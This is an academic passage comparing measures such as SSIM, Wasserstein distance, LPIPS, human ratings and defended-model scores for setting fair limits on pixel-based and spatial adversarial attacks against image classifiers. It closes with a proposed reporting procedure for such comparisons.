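Comparing pixel changes and movements on a common scale requires a measure that depends only on the original and altered images, not on how the attacker changed one into the other. Pixel norms do this but give large values to shifts that people barely notice. The main alternatives are SSIM, the Wasserstein distance and LPIPS. Researchers can also ask people to judge the images, but the result then depends on the question.

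### SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images window by window. Guo and colleagues describe it as a combination of luminance, contrast and structure, with values from −1 to 1, where values closer to 1 mean greater similarity. For a window with mean brightness μ₁ in one image and μ₂ in the other, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, the usual formula is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

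The terms with μ compare brightness, and those with σ compare contrast and structure. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat windows, and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

The table applies the formula to single windows.

| Window | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey, 0.5 | Every value raised by 8/255 | 0.998 |
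| Uniform grey, 0.5 | Half the values raised by 8/255, half lowered | 0.48 |
| Strong texture (standard deviation 0.22) | The same noise, unrelated to the texture | 0.99 |
| Middle of a smooth ramp from 0.1 to 0.9 | Shift by one pixel | 0.999 |
| Black and white stripes, one pixel wide | Shift by one pixel | −0.996 |

The changes in the first two rows have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size, but the brightening barely changes SSIM, while the noise halves it. The same noise hardly lowers SSIM on a textured surface, where it is also harder to see. Like the pixel norms, however, SSIM measures shifts poorly because it compares values at the same position in both images. For example, moving fine stripes by one pixel gives nearly the lowest possible score.

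### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness like sand spread over the pixels. It is the least work needed to turn one image into the other, where work is the amount of brightness moved times the distance it travels. Both images must have the same total brightness, so the experimenter scales them first. Dividing the work by that total gives a distance in pixels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter published attacks based on this distance in 2019. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) groups these attacks with the spatial attacks.

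Suppose a white square of 10 by 10 pixels moves 3 pixels to the right on a black background. All the brightness moves 3 pixels, so the distance is 3. A shift of 6 pixels would give a distance of 6, whereas the ℓ2 distance depends on how much the old and new squares overlap.

Noise produces a much smaller distance. If an attacker raises and lowers neighbouring pixels of a uniform grey image with the value 0.5 by 8/255 in a checkerboard pattern, about 3% of the brightness moves by one pixel, for a distance of 0.03. But if the attacker raises the whole left half of a 32 by 32 image by 8/255 and lowers the right half by the same amount, the brightness has to travel 16 pixels on average, and the distance is 0.5, although the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes are the same as before.

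This measure also depends on which parts of the picture are bright. If the square is black and the 924 pixels around it are white, shifting it by 3 pixels moves only a small share of the total brightness. The distance falls from 3 to 0.32, although people see the same movement. Scaling to equal brightness causes another problem, because an image dimmed to half its brightness is then at distance zero from the original.

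### LPIPS

LPIPS compares the features that a neural network, usually one trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG, computes from the two images. At each position in each layer, the network outputs a vector with one value per channel, which LPIPS scales to length 1. It then divides each layer's values by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate. Laidlaw and colleagues join all of an image's scaled values into one vector and define the LPIPS distance as the Euclidean distance between the two images' vectors.

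For example, suppose a layer with two channels outputs (3, 4) at one position for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one. Scaled to length 1, these are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the layer has four positions and the other three don't change, the layer contributes 0.28 / √4 = 0.14.

The original LPIPS also weights the channels to fit human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues omit these weights. Because the distance depends on the network and the weights, an LPIPS of 0.1 in one paper may not be comparable to 0.1 in another.

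LPIPS measures both noise and shifts by how much they change the features. This gives it an advantage over pixel norms, but a shift that people can't see may still change the features a good deal.

### How the measures react to small shifts

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, first tested which shifts people notice. They cut 256 by 256 pixel patches from 50 photographs and paired each with a second crop of the same photograph, shifted by 0 to 9 pixels. Participants saw the two patches side by side, knew there might be a shift, and said whether the images were the same. After excluding two people who failed a check, the researchers had 150 responses for each shift size.

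| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses of "same" | 93.3% | 80.7% | 56.0% | 34.7% | 26.7% | 10.0% |

A one-pixel shift is hard to see, but most responses identified a three-pixel shift. These figures are rough. The margin of error at two pixels would be about eight percentage points even if all responses were independent.

Ghildyal and Liu then took a public collection of image triples, each with a reference and two distorted versions, and used each measure to pick the version closer to the reference. They shifted both distorted versions sideways by the same number of pixels and counted how often the choice changed. The table also gives each measure's agreement with people on the unshifted images, where guessing would score 50%.

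| Measure, images 256 pixels wide | Flips, 1 pixel | Flips, 2 pixels | Flips, 3 pixels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 3.59% | 7.55% | 10.82% | 62.92% |
| SSIM | 3.16% | 7.20% | 13.73% | 61.41% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 2.81% | 3.41% | 3.84% | 68.59% |
| PIM-1 | 0.79% | 1.70% | 2.52% | 67.45% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | 0.57% | 1.06% | 1.50% | 70.48% |

SSIM is no better than ℓ2 at matching human judgements or at staying stable under a three-pixel shift. LPIPS is only slightly more stable than ℓ2 under a one-pixel shift, but much more stable under a three-pixel shift. On images 64 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift reversed 6.79% of LPIPS decisions, more than twice the rate on the larger images. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the problem is probably worse there.

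Part of the cause is that networks skip positions. AlexNet's first layer computes features only at every fourth pixel, so a one-pixel shift changes which details fall on the sampled positions. Ghildyal and Liu made the network sample more densely and blur its features slightly before discarding any. With both changes, the flip rate after a one-pixel shift was 0.57%, compared with 2.87% for an LPIPS network they had trained in the same way, and agreement with people barely changed.

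PIM, another learned measure, was trained on neighbouring video frames, which often differ by small movements. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), which introduced PIM, tested how well several measures predict whether people call two images the same. After a two-pixel shift, the scores of two traditional measures fell by about 18 points. LPIPS lost about 7 points without its fitted weights and 3 with them, while PIM lost less than one. The paper assumes that people's answers would stay the same after such a shift, which is doubtful because 44% of Ghildyal and Liu's responses identified such a shift.

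A measure can be too tolerant of movement, since one that ignored it entirely would place no limit on a spatial attack. Ghildyal and Liu therefore also checked how well each measure predicts which shifts people notice. On a scale where 1 is perfect, SSIM scored 0.722, ordinary AlexNet LPIPS 0.757 and the shift-tolerant version 0.771, a small improvement. Replacing LPIPS with the shift-tolerant version would still allow spatial attacks to make larger shifts under the same numerical limit, and might change their rank against FGSM.

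### Attacks on the measure itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so adversarial changes can fool it too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) demonstrates this with two attacks on 30 photographs. One moves the image towards a completely different picture while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original fixed, and the results look very different from the originals. The other barely changes the image, either to the eye or in ℓ2, but raises its LPIPS distance from the original to 3.12 times the average distance between two different photographs, using VGG features.

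The paper's remedy, also named E-LPIPS, averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the images. The first attack moved images about five times as far in ℓ2 under ordinary LPIPS as under E-LPIPS. But in Ghildyal and Liu's tests, a one-pixel shift reversed 5.84% of E-LPIPS's decisions, twice as many as for LPIPS. Resistance to deliberate attacks and tolerance of small shifts are therefore separate requirements.

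*R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that pixel changes of at most 0.05 can push LPIPS above 0.5 on nearly all validation images of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal (2023) used FGSM, PGD and the spatial attack stAdv against the similarity measures themselves. Given a reference and two distorted images, he altered the one closer to the reference until the measure rated the other as closer. FGSM and PGD worked against every measure in the study, and images made with stAdv to fool LPIPS also fooled other measures.

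Ordinary attacks on classifiers aren't designed to fool LPIPS, so these results show the worst case rather than the typical error. They may still matter for FGSM, because its changes exploit the features of one network and LPIPS uses the features of another. If the two networks share weaknesses, LPIPS would overstate how different FGSM images look. Optimizing an attack under an LPIPS limit pushes the error the other way, because the limit leaves more room for visible changes that LPIPS underrates.

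### An 8/255 attack beside a two-pixel crop

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) measured a pixel attack and a slight geometric change on the same scale. They attacked four models that answer questions about images, using PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 to alter each model's confidence but not its answer. To show how large the image changes were, they computed LPIPS and SSIM for the attacked images and for two harmless edits: saving as a high-quality JPEG, and cropping by two pixels before resizing.

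| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack and the crop are nearly the same size when measured by LPIPS. The crop is a much larger change when measured by SSIM, at 0.304 below a perfect score compared with 0.108 for the attack. Matching attacks by SSIM would allow far less movement than matching them by LPIPS, and matching them by pixel norms would allow even less in images with sharp edges.

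The LPIPS match holds only on average. Across the 12 combinations of model and test set, the attack's mean ranged from 0.051 to 0.080 and exceeded the crop's mean in two of them. The highest value for a single image was 0.385, about five times the crop's mean. An attack limit has to hold for every image, so the experimenter would have to compute LPIPS for each one instead of treating 8/255 as equivalent to two pixels. The equivalence would also change with resolution, because two pixels are a much larger part of a CIFAR-10 image than of a typical photograph.

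The match also does not show which kind of attack is stronger, because the crop was a fixed edit that nobody had chosen for its effect on the model. To rank the two, the experimenter would need to search all rotations and shifts with an LPIPS of at most 0.067, search all pixel changes under the same limit, and count the errors each search caused.

Two changes with equal LPIPS can both be visible. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that some of their attacked images look altered on close inspection, and they don't claim that their changes are invisible. Neither do Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) in *RAID*, which presents a collection of adversarial images made to test detectors of AI-generated pictures.

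| ℓ∞ limit in RAID | Mean LPIPS (standard deviation) | Mean SSIM (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 (0.07) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| 16/255 | 0.24 (0.13) | 0.63 (0.12) |
| 32/255 | 0.40 (0.16) | 0.47 (0.13) |

Eddoubi and colleagues note that a lower LPIPS is evidence of lower measured distortion, but not that people can't see the change. They therefore avoid calling even the 8/255 images imperceptible. Shirian and colleagues give the same warning about their results from LPIPS and from DISTS, another learned measure, which compares texture as well as structure.

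In RAID, at a pixel limit of 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is almost as large as the mean, so LPIPS varies widely between images under the same limit. A single LPIPS value is also unlikely to be the threshold of visibility for every image.

### FGSM, DeepFool and stAdv by LPIPS

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) used the same learned distances to measure FGSM, DeepFool and the spatial attack stAdv. They attacked a ResNet-50 on the 8,533 CIFAR-10 test images that were colourful enough for their own method, which displaces colour but not brightness. They ran the pixel attacks with Foolbox's default parameters and wrote their own version of stAdv. They averaged the distances over the images that fooled the network.

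| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.1% | 0.138 | 0.129 |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.151 | 0.123 |
| PGD | 100% | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 0.048 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| Colour displacement | 98.1% | 0.009 | 0.023 |

stAdv caused more errors than FGSM with about a seventh of its LPIPS distance. This is good evidence that, on this network, stAdv was more effective than FGSM as configured, but it doesn't favour moving pixels in general. The Carlini-Wagner attack recolours pixels, as FGSM does, and needed less than a third of stAdv's LPIPS distance. The large gap between FGSM and stAdv therefore owes much to FGSM's fixed step size.

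DeepFool's LPIPS distance is surprisingly large for an attack that looks for the smallest change. It is 25 times that of the Carlini-Wagner attack and higher than FGSM's. Either the default settings made DeepFool's changes much larger than necessary, or changes that were small in a pixel norm had unusually large effects on the features. The first explanation seems more likely, because a gap this large is hard to reconcile with DeepFool's usual ℓ2 results. By DISTS, however, DeepFool's distance is smaller than FGSM's.

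The averages also cover different images. FGSM's average distance includes only the 53.1% of images it caused the classifier to misclassify, while DeepFool's includes all the difficult ones. A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against LPIPS for each attack, using for FGSM the successful ε with the lowest LPIPS on each image.

Separate curves for each attack could miss combinations that are more effective at the same LPIPS distance. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) combined pixel changes with a recolouring attack, which applies one smooth colour change to the whole image. At a given strength, a mixture of the two had a lower LPIPS than either attack alone. The paper cites Jordan and colleagues, who had earlier found the same for stAdv combined with pixel changes.

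### How visible people find the attacks

LPIPS is useful as a common scale only if it follows human judgement across different kinds of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with seven attacks on ImageNet-100. Two used pixel norms (ℓ∞ and ℓ2), one was stAdv, one changed the colours, and one altered the values that JPEG compression stores. The other two were new attacks that search directly under an LPIPS limit. They chose a small, medium and large size for each attack.

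Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original image and its attacked version in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then said whether the two images were the same or different. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs and defined an attack's perceptibility as the share of "different" answers. When the two images were identical, only 4.1% of answers were "different".

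Across attacks and sizes, average LPIPS correlated strongly with perceptibility (0.94 with AlexNet features). Even LPIPS computed with a randomly weighted network correlated better than ℓ2 distance. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite an earlier perceptual study in which Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) found that limits on pixel norms are a poor approximation of what people perceive.

The correlation of 0.94 is strong evidence that LPIPS can compare the average visibility of these attacks, including stAdv. It is weaker evidence about individual images, because averaging removes the differences between them. The study included no rotations or shifts of the whole image, so it doesn't show whether LPIPS measures their visibility fairly. Participants judged subtle changes, and a 30° rotation is far larger than those.

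Each of the three sizes was similarly perceptible across attacks, so Laidlaw and colleagues could compare the attacks at roughly equal visibility. These are their accuracy figures at the medium size. The last two networks used perceptual adversarial training, which trains on images within an LPIPS limit. One computed LPIPS from its own features and the other from AlexNet's.

| Network, ImageNet-100 | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | stAdv |
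|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ changes | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Trained on ℓ2 changes | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% |
| Trained on stAdv | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% |
| Perceptual training, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% |
| Perceptual training, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% |

When the attacks are matched by visibility, whether ℓ∞ changes or stAdv is stronger depends on the network. stAdv was far stronger on the network trained on ℓ∞ changes and far weaker on the one trained on stAdv. The order also differed between the two perceptually trained networks, which had trained on neither attack. All three attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so the medium size is too large to rank them on that network.

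The two pixel attacks rank more consistently. The ℓ2 attack left lower accuracy than the ℓ∞ attack on all five networks where accuracy didn't fall to zero. This fits the researchers' conclusion that, of the five attacks with conventional limits, ℓ2 attacks are the strongest relative to how visible they are. The pixel attacks here were versions of AutoAttack, so the result is only weak evidence about FGSM, which searches much less thoroughly.

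The two attacks that searched under an LPIPS limit were stronger relative to their visibility than all five other attacks. One of them, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, adds a penalty to its objective whenever the LPIPS distance exceeds the limit, and adjusts the penalty's weight during the search. It reduced the accuracy of every network in the table to 2.4% or less. Neither FGSM nor stAdv is the best attack under an LPIPS limit, because each can produce only some of the images that the limit allows.

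Researchers could also set attack sizes from people's answers, without LPIPS. Suppose they want changes that people notice in 25% of pairs. In Ghildyal and Liu's study, people noticed a one-pixel shift in 19.3% of pairs and a two-pixel shift in 44%, so linear interpolation gives a limit of about 1.2 pixels. The same participants could then judge FGSM images made from the same photographs with several values of ε. But people can't take part in the search itself, because a grid of 775 rotations and shifts for each of 1,000 images would need 775,000 judgements, about 55 times as many as Laidlaw and colleagues collected.

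The way the images are displayed also affects what viewers notice. If two images appear one after the other in the same place, a shift may look like a small jump, whereas viewers of side-by-side images have to compare positions across a gap. An experimenter should therefore use the same display for every attack, although that display may still make one kind of change easier to notice than another.

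### Visible, natural or still the same object

Studies with human participants often mix up whether a change is visible, whether the image looks natural and whether people would still give it the same label. The answers to these three questions can differ widely for the same attack.

Aydin and colleagues tested whether people could see the distortions. Participants saw an original beside a second image, with no time limit, and said whether the second was the same or slightly distorted. For stAdv, 50.51% of the answers were "same", far below the 87.01% for identical pairs. In the earlier study by Xiao and colleagues, participants picked the stAdv image as the more realistic one 47.01% of the time, close to that study's benchmark of 50%. The two stAdv figures are similar, but they support different conclusions because the benchmarks differ.

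Some of the "distorted" answers for stAdv were presumably false alarms, since participants also called 13% of identical pairs distorted. If people who saw no change made this mistake at the same rate for the other pairs, they really saw a change in about 42% of the stAdv pairs and about 11% of the colour displacement pairs, which received 77.53% "same" answers. The study used only ten photographs, so these shares could be quite different for other pictures. The paper also reports 1,860 answers, which is puzzling because 77 participants with 30 answers each would give 2,310.

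An altered image can look natural even when a careful viewer can see that it differs from the original. Whether it matters more that the image looks natural or that it matches the original depends on whether the viewer has the original for comparison. Someone checking a single uploaded photograph doesn't, and may miss a slight bend in a wall, but someone comparing a processed medical scan with the stored original could spot a similar distortion.

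Laidlaw and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of allowed set. The first contains only images altered in ways people can't perceive, while the second contains every image that people and the classifier label differently, however obvious the alteration. An image with a sticker on a road sign, or one rotated by 30°, belongs only to the second set if people still recognise the object but the classifier mislabels it.

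The choice of question can therefore determine which attack ranks higher. In the following invented example, an experimenter limits each attack to the largest size at which 90% of participants give the favourable answer.

| Question put to participants (invented results) | FGSM limit | Rotation limit | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it look identical to the original? | 3/255 | 1° | 55% | 88% |
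| Does it look like an ordinary photograph? | 8/255 | 8° | 30% | 62% |
| Does it still show the same object? | 16/255 | 40° | 24% | 15% |

FGSM is the stronger attack if the images have to look identical or natural, and rotation is stronger if they only have to keep their labels. All three comparisons apply the same requirement to both attacks, and none of them is wrong.

Only the question about labels matches the usual definition of an adversarial example, but the human studies by Xiao, Laidlaw, Aydin and their colleagues asked about realism or visible differences instead. The claim that a 30° rotation keeps the label therefore rests mainly on everyday experience. It is convincing for photographs of animals and vehicles, but less so for handwriting, where a tilted 1 can resemble a 7. Researchers could test it simply by asking participants to name what they see in each rotated image, without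 showing them the original.

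## Scores relative to defended models, and what a fair comparison must report

Image distances and human ratings compare an altered image with its original. Another way to measure an attack's strength is by how accurate a network can be under the attack after training against it. An attack of a given size counts as strong if the trained network still makes many errors. This puts recolouring and moving pixels on one scale, in percentage points of accuracy, without anyone having to judge how similar two images look.

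### Accuracy relative to networks trained on the attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a score on this idea. For each attack A and size ε, they trained networks on images altered by A and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached under A at size ε. They call this value the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. A model's score against the attack, called UAR (for unforeseen adversarial robustness), is

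UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six sizes) / (sum of the ATA values at the same six sizes)

A score of 100 means the model does as well as networks trained on this attack. The following invented example uses three sizes instead of six.

| Attack size | Tested model | Best network trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 84% |
| Medium | 45% | 75% |
| Large | 4% | 41% |
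| Sum | 129 | 200 |

The score is 100 × 129 / 200 = 64.5. It would be 95 with the small size alone and 10 with the large size alone, so it depends heavily on the choice of sizes. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, a network trained on ℓ2 changes seemed to resist Elastic, an attack related to stAdv that smooths the displacements, until they increased the distortion.

Kang and colleagues therefore set the range of sizes separately for each attack. The range starts at the largest size that barely lowers the accuracy of a network trained on it. On ImageNet-100, that network's accuracy must be within 3 points of the 87% that a network reaches on clean images. The range ends where the trained network's accuracy falls below 25% or where the images confuse people. Within this range, they double the size repeatedly and keep the six sizes whose ATA values come closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack.

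Their test suite, ImageNet-UA, averages the UAR over six attacks to give a score called mUAR. The attacks are ℓ1 changes, Elastic, changes to JPEG-compressed data, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). Some results on ImageNet-100 follow, with limits converted to pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
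| ℓ∞ changes up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 changes up to 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ up to 16/255 and ℓ2 up to 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on larger ℓ∞ changes raised the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the other attacks (mUAR) from 42.3 to 31.8. Kang and colleagues conclude that the network fits ℓ∞ changes at the expense of robustness to other attacks. Part of the drop may come from lower clean accuracy, which fell by about 16% while mUAR fell by 25%. An evaluation with ℓ∞ attacks alone would have shown only the improvement.

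Kaufmann et al. proposed a larger suite with its own combined score. According to *Position* (2024), the suite has 18 attacks, none limited by a pixel norm.

### Dividing at each size

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) divides one network's accuracy by the other's at each size, then averages, and calls the result the competitiveness ratio. In the invented example, the ratios are 95.2, 60.0 and 9.8, so the average is 55.0 instead of 64.5. This method gives the large and small sizes equal weight, whereas UAR gives the small size more weight because both networks are more accurate there. A worst-case version takes the lowest ratio, 9.8.

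The benchmark covers 16 defended CIFAR-10 models and nine kinds of attack at 20 sizes each. To get the reference accuracy, Dai and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on each attack and averaged their results. The highest average ratio was 67.76, but no model had a worst-case ratio above 3.30. A ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. So every model fails almost completely against at least one attack in the set, although a network trained on that attack would do far better.

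The two attacks that displace pixels, stAdv and Elastic, produced the lowest ratios on average. The best ratio for any model was 50.35 against stAdv and 38.48 against Elastic. None of the 16 models had trained on either attack, and most had trained on changes to pixel values, so the low ratios show that resistance to such changes carries over poorly to displacement. Dai and colleagues describe stAdv and Elastic as generally the hardest attacks to defend against, but the ratios don't show that displacement is inherently harder to resist, because they already divide by what a network can achieve when it trains on the attack.

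Rotations and shifts of the whole image don't count towards the ranking, because Dai and colleagues found them much weaker than stAdv. That finding is doubtful because they searched for the worst transformation with PGD, and gradient searches do badly on rotations. They also limited changes to the entries of the transformation matrix to less than 0.1, which rules out rotations of more than about 6°. A full grid search up to 30° might have produced a very different result.

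### Matching attack sizes by trained accuracy

These scores rank models, but one could also use their denominators to match the sizes of different attacks. Dai and colleagues define an attack's strength as the lowest error rate any model can achieve under it, and estimate that rate with the ResNet-18 networks trained on the attack. Two attacks would then be the same size if the networks trained on each did equally well against it. Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 values give an example of such a match. They measure the size of the Elastic attack by its largest displacement before smoothing.

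| ℓ∞ limit | Trained accuracy | Elastic size | Trained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 81.6% | 0.25 | 81.3% |
| 8/255 | 71.3% | 0.5 | 72.1% |
| 16/255 | 46.5% | 2 | 45.4% |

By this standard, 8/255 is equivalent to an Elastic size of about 0.5. Doubling the pixel limit to 16/255 corresponds to four times the displacement, so even these two attacks' limits can't be converted using a constant ratio.

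Matched sizes don't produce a stable ranking either. Kang and colleagues chose each attack's six sizes to have similar ATA values, so their scores allow a rough test of this. Multiplying a network's UAR by the average ATA gives its average accuracy over the six sizes. The table shows these averages for three ImageNet-100 networks.

| Network | Average accuracy, ℓ∞ | Average accuracy, Elastic |
|---|---|---|
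| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ up to 8/255 and Elastic up to 4 | 21.2% | 43.6% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ up to 16/255 and Elastic up to 8 | 41.7% | 28.8% |

The ℓ∞ attack is stronger on the first two networks and Elastic is stronger on the third, although the last two networks differ only in the sizes used in training. The attacks are not perfectly matched, since the average ATA is 60.5% for ℓ∞ and 67.1% for Elastic. But this mismatch makes Elastic slightly milder, so it can't explain why Elastic is stronger on the third network.

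Dai and colleagues' stability constant supports the same conclusion. They take pairs of attacks whose strengths differ by at most 3 percentage points, with at least one attack in each pair within what the model trained on. For each pair, they divide the difference in the model's accuracy by the difference in strength, and the constant is the largest result. For the perceptually trained network of Laidlaw and colleagues, it was 5,823. Tiny differences in strength inflate this ratio, but with three reference networks and 10,000 test images, the smallest possible nonzero difference is 1/300 of a percentage point. The network's accuracy must therefore have differed by at least 19 points between two attacks of almost identical strength.

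The match also depends on the reference networks and on how thoroughly the experimenter attacks them. The next table lists three earlier CIFAR-10 results for networks trained on rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels, each with the interpolated ℓ∞ limit at which Kang and colleagues' networks had the same accuracy.

| Result for rotations and shifts | Accuracy | Equivalent ℓ∞ limit |
|---|---|---|
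| Engstrom and colleagues, random training, gradient search | 85.92% | 2.5/255 |
| The same network, grid search | 58.92% | 11/255 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, adversarial training | about 83% | 3.4/255 |

The same rotations and shifts can be equivalent to an ℓ∞ limit anywhere from 2.5/255 to 11/255. A weak search understates their strength because it misses errors on the trained network, and a weak training method overstates it. The measured ℓ∞ accuracy also depends on the attack. At 8/255, Kang and colleagues measured 71.3% accuracy using attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class, which are easier to resist, while Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% using untargeted PGD.

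An attack that is hard to train against therefore looks strong for that reason alone. If someone found a better way to train against rotations, a 30° rotation would count as a "smaller" change, although the images would look the same to people. Likewise, an attack that networks easily learn to resist looks weak. On ImageNet-100, networks trained on fog were still 64.7% accurate at the largest fog size, where Kang and colleagues stopped because the images had begun to confuse people. Networks trained on ℓ∞ changes were 40.1% accurate at 16/255. Judged by trained accuracy, fog that starts to confuse people would count as a smaller change than pixel noise they can see through.

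Other ways of matching attacks by their success have the same weakness. Shirian and colleagues looked for the smallest cap on individual pixel changes that let an ℓ1 attack keep at least 95% of its success. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary model and dataset, this cap ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. They chose the cap separately for each setting and never transferred it to another.

### What a common measure would need

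A measure that could set fair limits for FGSM, DeepFool and spatial attacks would have to meet five requirements.

The measure used to compare the attacks must be defined on pairs of images. It must also generally grow with the size of each attack, or a limit on the measure wouldn't limit the attack. There are exceptions because a striped image can be shifted until its stripes line up with the original again. The two images are then identical, so any measure of the difference between them must be zero.

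Equal values of the distance measure must correspond to changes that look equally large to people, whether pixels have changed colour or moved. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look dramatically different from it.

The measure must not depend on the attacked model, or a limit would change whenever someone tested a new network. Curl and colleagues could compute SSIM and ℓ2 once for each set of attacked images and reuse the values for every network they tested. An attacker also shouldn't be able to make an obvious change while keeping the value low.

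| Measure | Defined on image pairs | Grows with attack size | Agrees with people | Independent of attacked model | Resists manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel norms | Yes | For recolouring; levels off for movement | No | Yes | Only at small limits |
| SSIM | Yes | For noise; erratic for movement | No | Yes | Partly |
| Wasserstein distance | Yes, after equalising brightness | For shifts; little for fine noise | No | Yes | No |
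| LPIPS | Yes | Usually | On average, for subtle changes | Yes, with a separate network | No |
| Human ratings | Yes | Until everyone notices | Yes, for the question asked | Yes | Mostly |
| Defended-model scores | No | Usually | No | Yes, but not of the reference networks | No |

Pixel norms level off because once a white square on a black background has moved by its own width, moving it further changes no more pixels. The Wasserstein distance can be manipulated because an attacker can dim the whole image without increasing the distance. LPIPS can be manipulated because adversarial changes can fool the network it uses. It is also no longer independent of the attacked model if the experimenter computes it from that model's own features, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in one version of their training. An experimenter can manipulate defended-model scores by training the reference networks badly,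 which makes an attack look stronger.

Human ratings come closest to meeting all five requirements. Since people can't take part in the search, the experimenter has to set the limits beforehand from their ratings of a sample of altered images. But the patterns that FGSM adds depend on the network it attacks, so noise of 8/255 may be easier to see when made against one network than against another. The sample should therefore include images made against the network under test.

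### A reporting procedure for several attacks

Until a better measure exists, an experimenter can still report FGSM, DeepFool and spatial attacks in a way that prevents most false rankings.

A fair comparison should first state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom in choosing an input. The attacker may need an altered image that people can't tell from a given original, or one that merely preserves the original's content. Some attackers need only an input that doesn't arouse suspicion, others need one that contains certain content, and some can submit anything. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will accept cropping and other obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight.

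The attacker's goal determines what to ask people. For the pirated boxing match, the limit on both noise and rotation would be the point at which viewers stop watching, which may be far beyond 8/255 or 30°. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make completely indistinguishable changes and found no convincing example. This weakens the usual argument for tiny pixel limits, at least where security is the motive.

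Carlini and colleagues agree that pixel-norm limits don't match real threats well, but defend them as a starting point because they are precisely defined and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. This is a good reason to test pixel attacks, but it doesn't justify treating any particular limit as the counterpart of a 30° rotation. *RoBIC* (2021) criticizes most benchmarks for setting limits arbitrarily even within a single norm.

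Once the limits are fixed, the experimenter should search each allowed set as fully as possible. FGSM alone is not enough for pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only attack, and note that its inventors meant it to show that networks behave almost linearly, not to test defences. They consider DeepFool still useful but easier to misapply than a plain gradient attack with many steps. A table can include both if it also includes a stronger attack with the same limit and doesn't present FGSM's result as the network's general resistance to pixel changes.

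Several checks can reveal a poor search. For gradient attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least ten random starting points and doubling the number of steps, which shouldn't produce more errors if the search was long enough. They also recommend running an attack that uses no gradients. If it succeeds where gradient attacks fail, something is probably wrong with the gradients. For rotations and shifts, halving the grid spacing is equivalent to doubling the steps. For any attack, Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking for hardness inversion, where a model appears more robust against an attacker who has strictly more freedom. Kurakin and colleagues saw an example with a one-step attack, where accuracy rose with the size limit.

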